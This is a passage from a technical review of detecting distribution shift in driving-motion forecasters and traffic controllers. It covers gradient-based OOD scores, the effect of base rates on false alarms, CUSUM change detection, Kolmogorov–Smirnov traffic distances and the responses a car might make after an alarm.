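A model's error can rise by a large percentage and still be lower than another model's. AutoBot degraded most in the environment test, from 2.5 to 3.5 metres, but its error was still below SceneTransformer's 4.6 metres. Collisions can also fall when position errors rise. The collision rate, the share of scenes in which a forecast path comes too close to another road user's actual path, fell by an average of 22% in the background-agent test and 5% in the environment test. It rose by 26% in the ego-safety test, where position errors rose least. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per test, so small differences between models may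 be due to chance.

### A detector that forecasts the past

ControlledShifts measures errors after the fact, when the recordings show where everyone went. A car on the road has to wait, since nobody can fully check a five-second forecast until five seconds have passed. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, avoid the wait by testing the model on movements that the car has already observed. Their detector works as follows:

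1. It starts from a trained motion-prediction model and keeps the encoder, the part that turns observed paths into a list of numbers. The encoder's weights don't change.
2. It splits each vehicle's observed path into an earlier and a later half, and stretches both by interpolation to the lengths that the model expects.
3. Using the training data, it trains a new decoder to forecast the later half from the encoder's summary of the earlier half. The decoder outputs several possible paths, each with a probability and a spread. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the actual path.
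4. On the road, it forecasts the later half of a newly observed path and computes the loss.
5. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers entering the decoder's last layer. This shows how the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly.
6. The length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the score. A high score should mean an unfamiliar scene.

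The gradient can rank scenes differently from the loss. In a one-dimensional version with forecast error e and predicted spread σ, the loss is e²/(2σ²) + ln σ, apart from a constant, and its slope with respect to the forecast position has size e/σ². An error of 1 metre with a spread of 2 metres gives a loss of 0.82 and a slope of 0.25. An error of 0.5 metres with a spread of 0.5 metres gives a loss of −0.19 and a slope of 2. The slope is steeper in the second case, despite the smaller error, because the predicted spread is smaller. This may be one reason the gradient worked much better than the loss in the experiments.

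De Vita and colleagues report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

| Test | Gradient detector | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen cities and weather | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Right turns absent from training | 71.3% | 61.0% |
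| Left turns absent from training | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| High speeds absent from training | 79.2% | 70.8% |

The first test combines two new cities, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, with rain, sleet and snow, so its single figure doesn't show which change was easier to detect. Using the loss instead of the gradient gave 51.0%, no better than guessing. Even with the gradient, the ordinary scene gets the higher score in 29% of pairs.

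The results for missing manoeuvres have a more serious problem, which is that unfamiliar scenes often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. De Vita and colleagues suspect that removing so many paths from the training set kept the model from training properly. An AUROC above 70% in these cases seems to depend on knowing that low scores mean unfamiliar scenes. No one could set an alarm threshold for a car without knowing which way the score would move.

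### False alarms when shifts are rare

AUROC doesn't depend on how common shifts are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, report an AUROC of 0.93 for a newer detector on motorway recordings. At a threshold that catches 95% of shifted cases, it also raises an alarm in 24% of ordinary ones. Applied to 10,000 scenes, those rates give the following results:

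| Shifted scenes | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 1,200 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 2,160 | 31% |
| 100 | 95 | 2,376 | 4% |

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more shifts. On recordings of dense city traffic in Beijing, where ordinary prediction errors vary more, the AUROC was 0.84 and the false-alarm rate at the same detection rate was 39%.

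Guo and Su's 2025 results show the effect. One version of their detector had an AUROC of 0.93 but an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.11. The second measure is roughly the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient.

Combining evidence over time helps. The 2025 detector uses a running total called CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[g(ε_t)/f(ε_t)])

Here f(ε_t) is the probability of the latest error in ordinary traffic, and g(ε_t) is its probability after a shift. An error that is twice as probable after a shift adds 0.69 to the total, and an error that is half as probable subtracts 0.69. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, so one odd forecast rarely triggers it. In simulated error sequences that switched between the low and high groups, the detector took 11 steps to detect a shift and raised a false alarm about every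 2,200 steps. At ten steps a second, the delay is 1.1 seconds and a false alarm occurs about every 3.7 minutes. These figures assume that the developer knows g in advance. In a separate comparison, not knowing g lengthened the delay from 8.2 to 12.4 steps.

Real shifts may be harder to detect than the ones in these tests. To test the 2026 detector, Guo and Su moved recorded paths by about half a metre as a stand-in for hazards such as snow or sudden cut-ins, which raised the average forecast error by 148%. In ControlledShifts, the average rises on a similar measure were between 13% and 24%.

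### Measuring traffic volumes directly

Where sensors count every vehicle, a developer can compare training and test traffic directly instead of waiting for forecasts to fail. Tonguz and Taschin (2025) did this for traffic-signal control, not driving, in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*. They trained a controller for one intersection in Orem, Utah, on traffic from 7 to 8 a.m. and tested it at other times that day.

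The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two distributions is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions, F₁ and F₂:

D = max_x |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Tonguz and Taschin apply it to the shares of vehicles making each of eight movements, such as a left turn from the north. The formula that they give for traffic, however, compares the individual shares and not the cumulative ones:

D = max_i |p_A(i) − p_B(i)|

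| Hour | Distance from training | Share of vehicles that got through | Travel time, including delayed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am | 0 | 98% | 74 s |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 89% | 221 s |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 70% | 315 s |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 66% | 635 s |

The last two hours have almost the same distance, but travel time is twice as long in the final hour. The distance depends only on each movement's share of traffic, so it stays at zero if every movement doubles. In further simulations that varied total volume separately, an extra 500 vehicles an hour increased travel time by 76% on average, compared with 42% for a rise of 0.02 in the distance.

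The distance also doesn't account for when vehicles arrive within the hour or how their drivers behave, so it would stay the same if drivers started following twice as closely. It keeps only the largest difference, so it can't distinguish a change in two movements from a change of the same size in all eight.

The measured distance also depends on the formula. If four movements with equal shares of 0.25 change to 0.27, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.23, the largest difference is 0.02 between individual shares but 0.04 between cumulative shares. If the new shares are instead ordered 0.27, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.23, the cumulative formula also gives 0.02. Tonguz and Taschin suggest a distance of 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles, as a possible point at which to withdraw the controller. In this example, whether the distance reaches that point depends on the formula and on the order in which the movements are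 numbered.

A car would struggle to use such a cut-off anyway. If it had counted 100 vehicles, the standard error of a share of one-eighth would be about 0.03, nearly as large as the cut-off.

### What a vehicle could do after an alarm

The simplest response is to slow down and leave more room. In the invented example of fast and slow driving, slowing down permanently is worthwhile only if the probability of heavy traffic is above 32%. With the error rates in the false-alarm table, a single alarm raises that probability from 1% to 4%, or from 10% to 31%, which isn't enough in either case. A slightly longer following distance has a smaller downside and could be worthwhile at a lower probability.

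A car could also hand control to another planner. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system that calculates which states a learned controller could soon reach and switches to a safety controller if any are unsafe. For a car, that calculation would need assumptions about how other drivers will move, and their behavior may have changed. A rule-based planner isn't necessarily safer. The MOBIL lane-changing rule, for example, performed poorly in dense traffic.

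A stopped car needs to predict little, but it is a hazard in a motorway lane. Asking a remote operator for help takes time, so it suits a car that is already stationary or moving slowly.

The available time limits all of these options. De Vita and colleagues also tested their detector in a driving simulator, with 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision. One second before impact, its AUROC was 99.9% for merging, 96.1% at an intersection and 95.8% at a roundabout. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second began braking at 7 metres per second squared one second before reaching a stationary obstacle, it would still hit the obstacle at about 4 metres per second, and one second is too short for a person to help. The test also measured how well the detector warned of collisions, not how well it detected changed traffic, and half of its episodes ended in a crash, a far higher share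 than in normal driving.

Of these driving studies, that simulator test comes closest to a closed-loop test of detection. The policy's actions affected what happened next, but the alarm never changed what the policy did. ControlledShifts uses recorded scenes and has no alarm. Guo and Su leave connecting detection to a fallback planner for future work, and Tonguz and Taschin don't test what happens when their controller is withdrawn.

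*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) tests an alarm and a response together, but with simulated walking robots. When prediction errors jump, the method discards old experience and continues training on new data. After gravity doubled, the robots recovered much faster than with ordinary continued training. The comparison covered the first 30,000 frames after the change, and a car can't spend that long relearning in traffic where its mistakes cause crashes.

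Closed-loop tests matter because the car's response to an alarm changes the traffic that the detector monitors. If the car slows down, drivers behind may overtake and cut in, which could raise the prediction errors and prolong the alarm. A suitable experiment would run the same policy with and without the response, in familiar and changed traffic. It would then compare the collisions prevented in changed traffic with the time lost to false alarms in familiar traffic.
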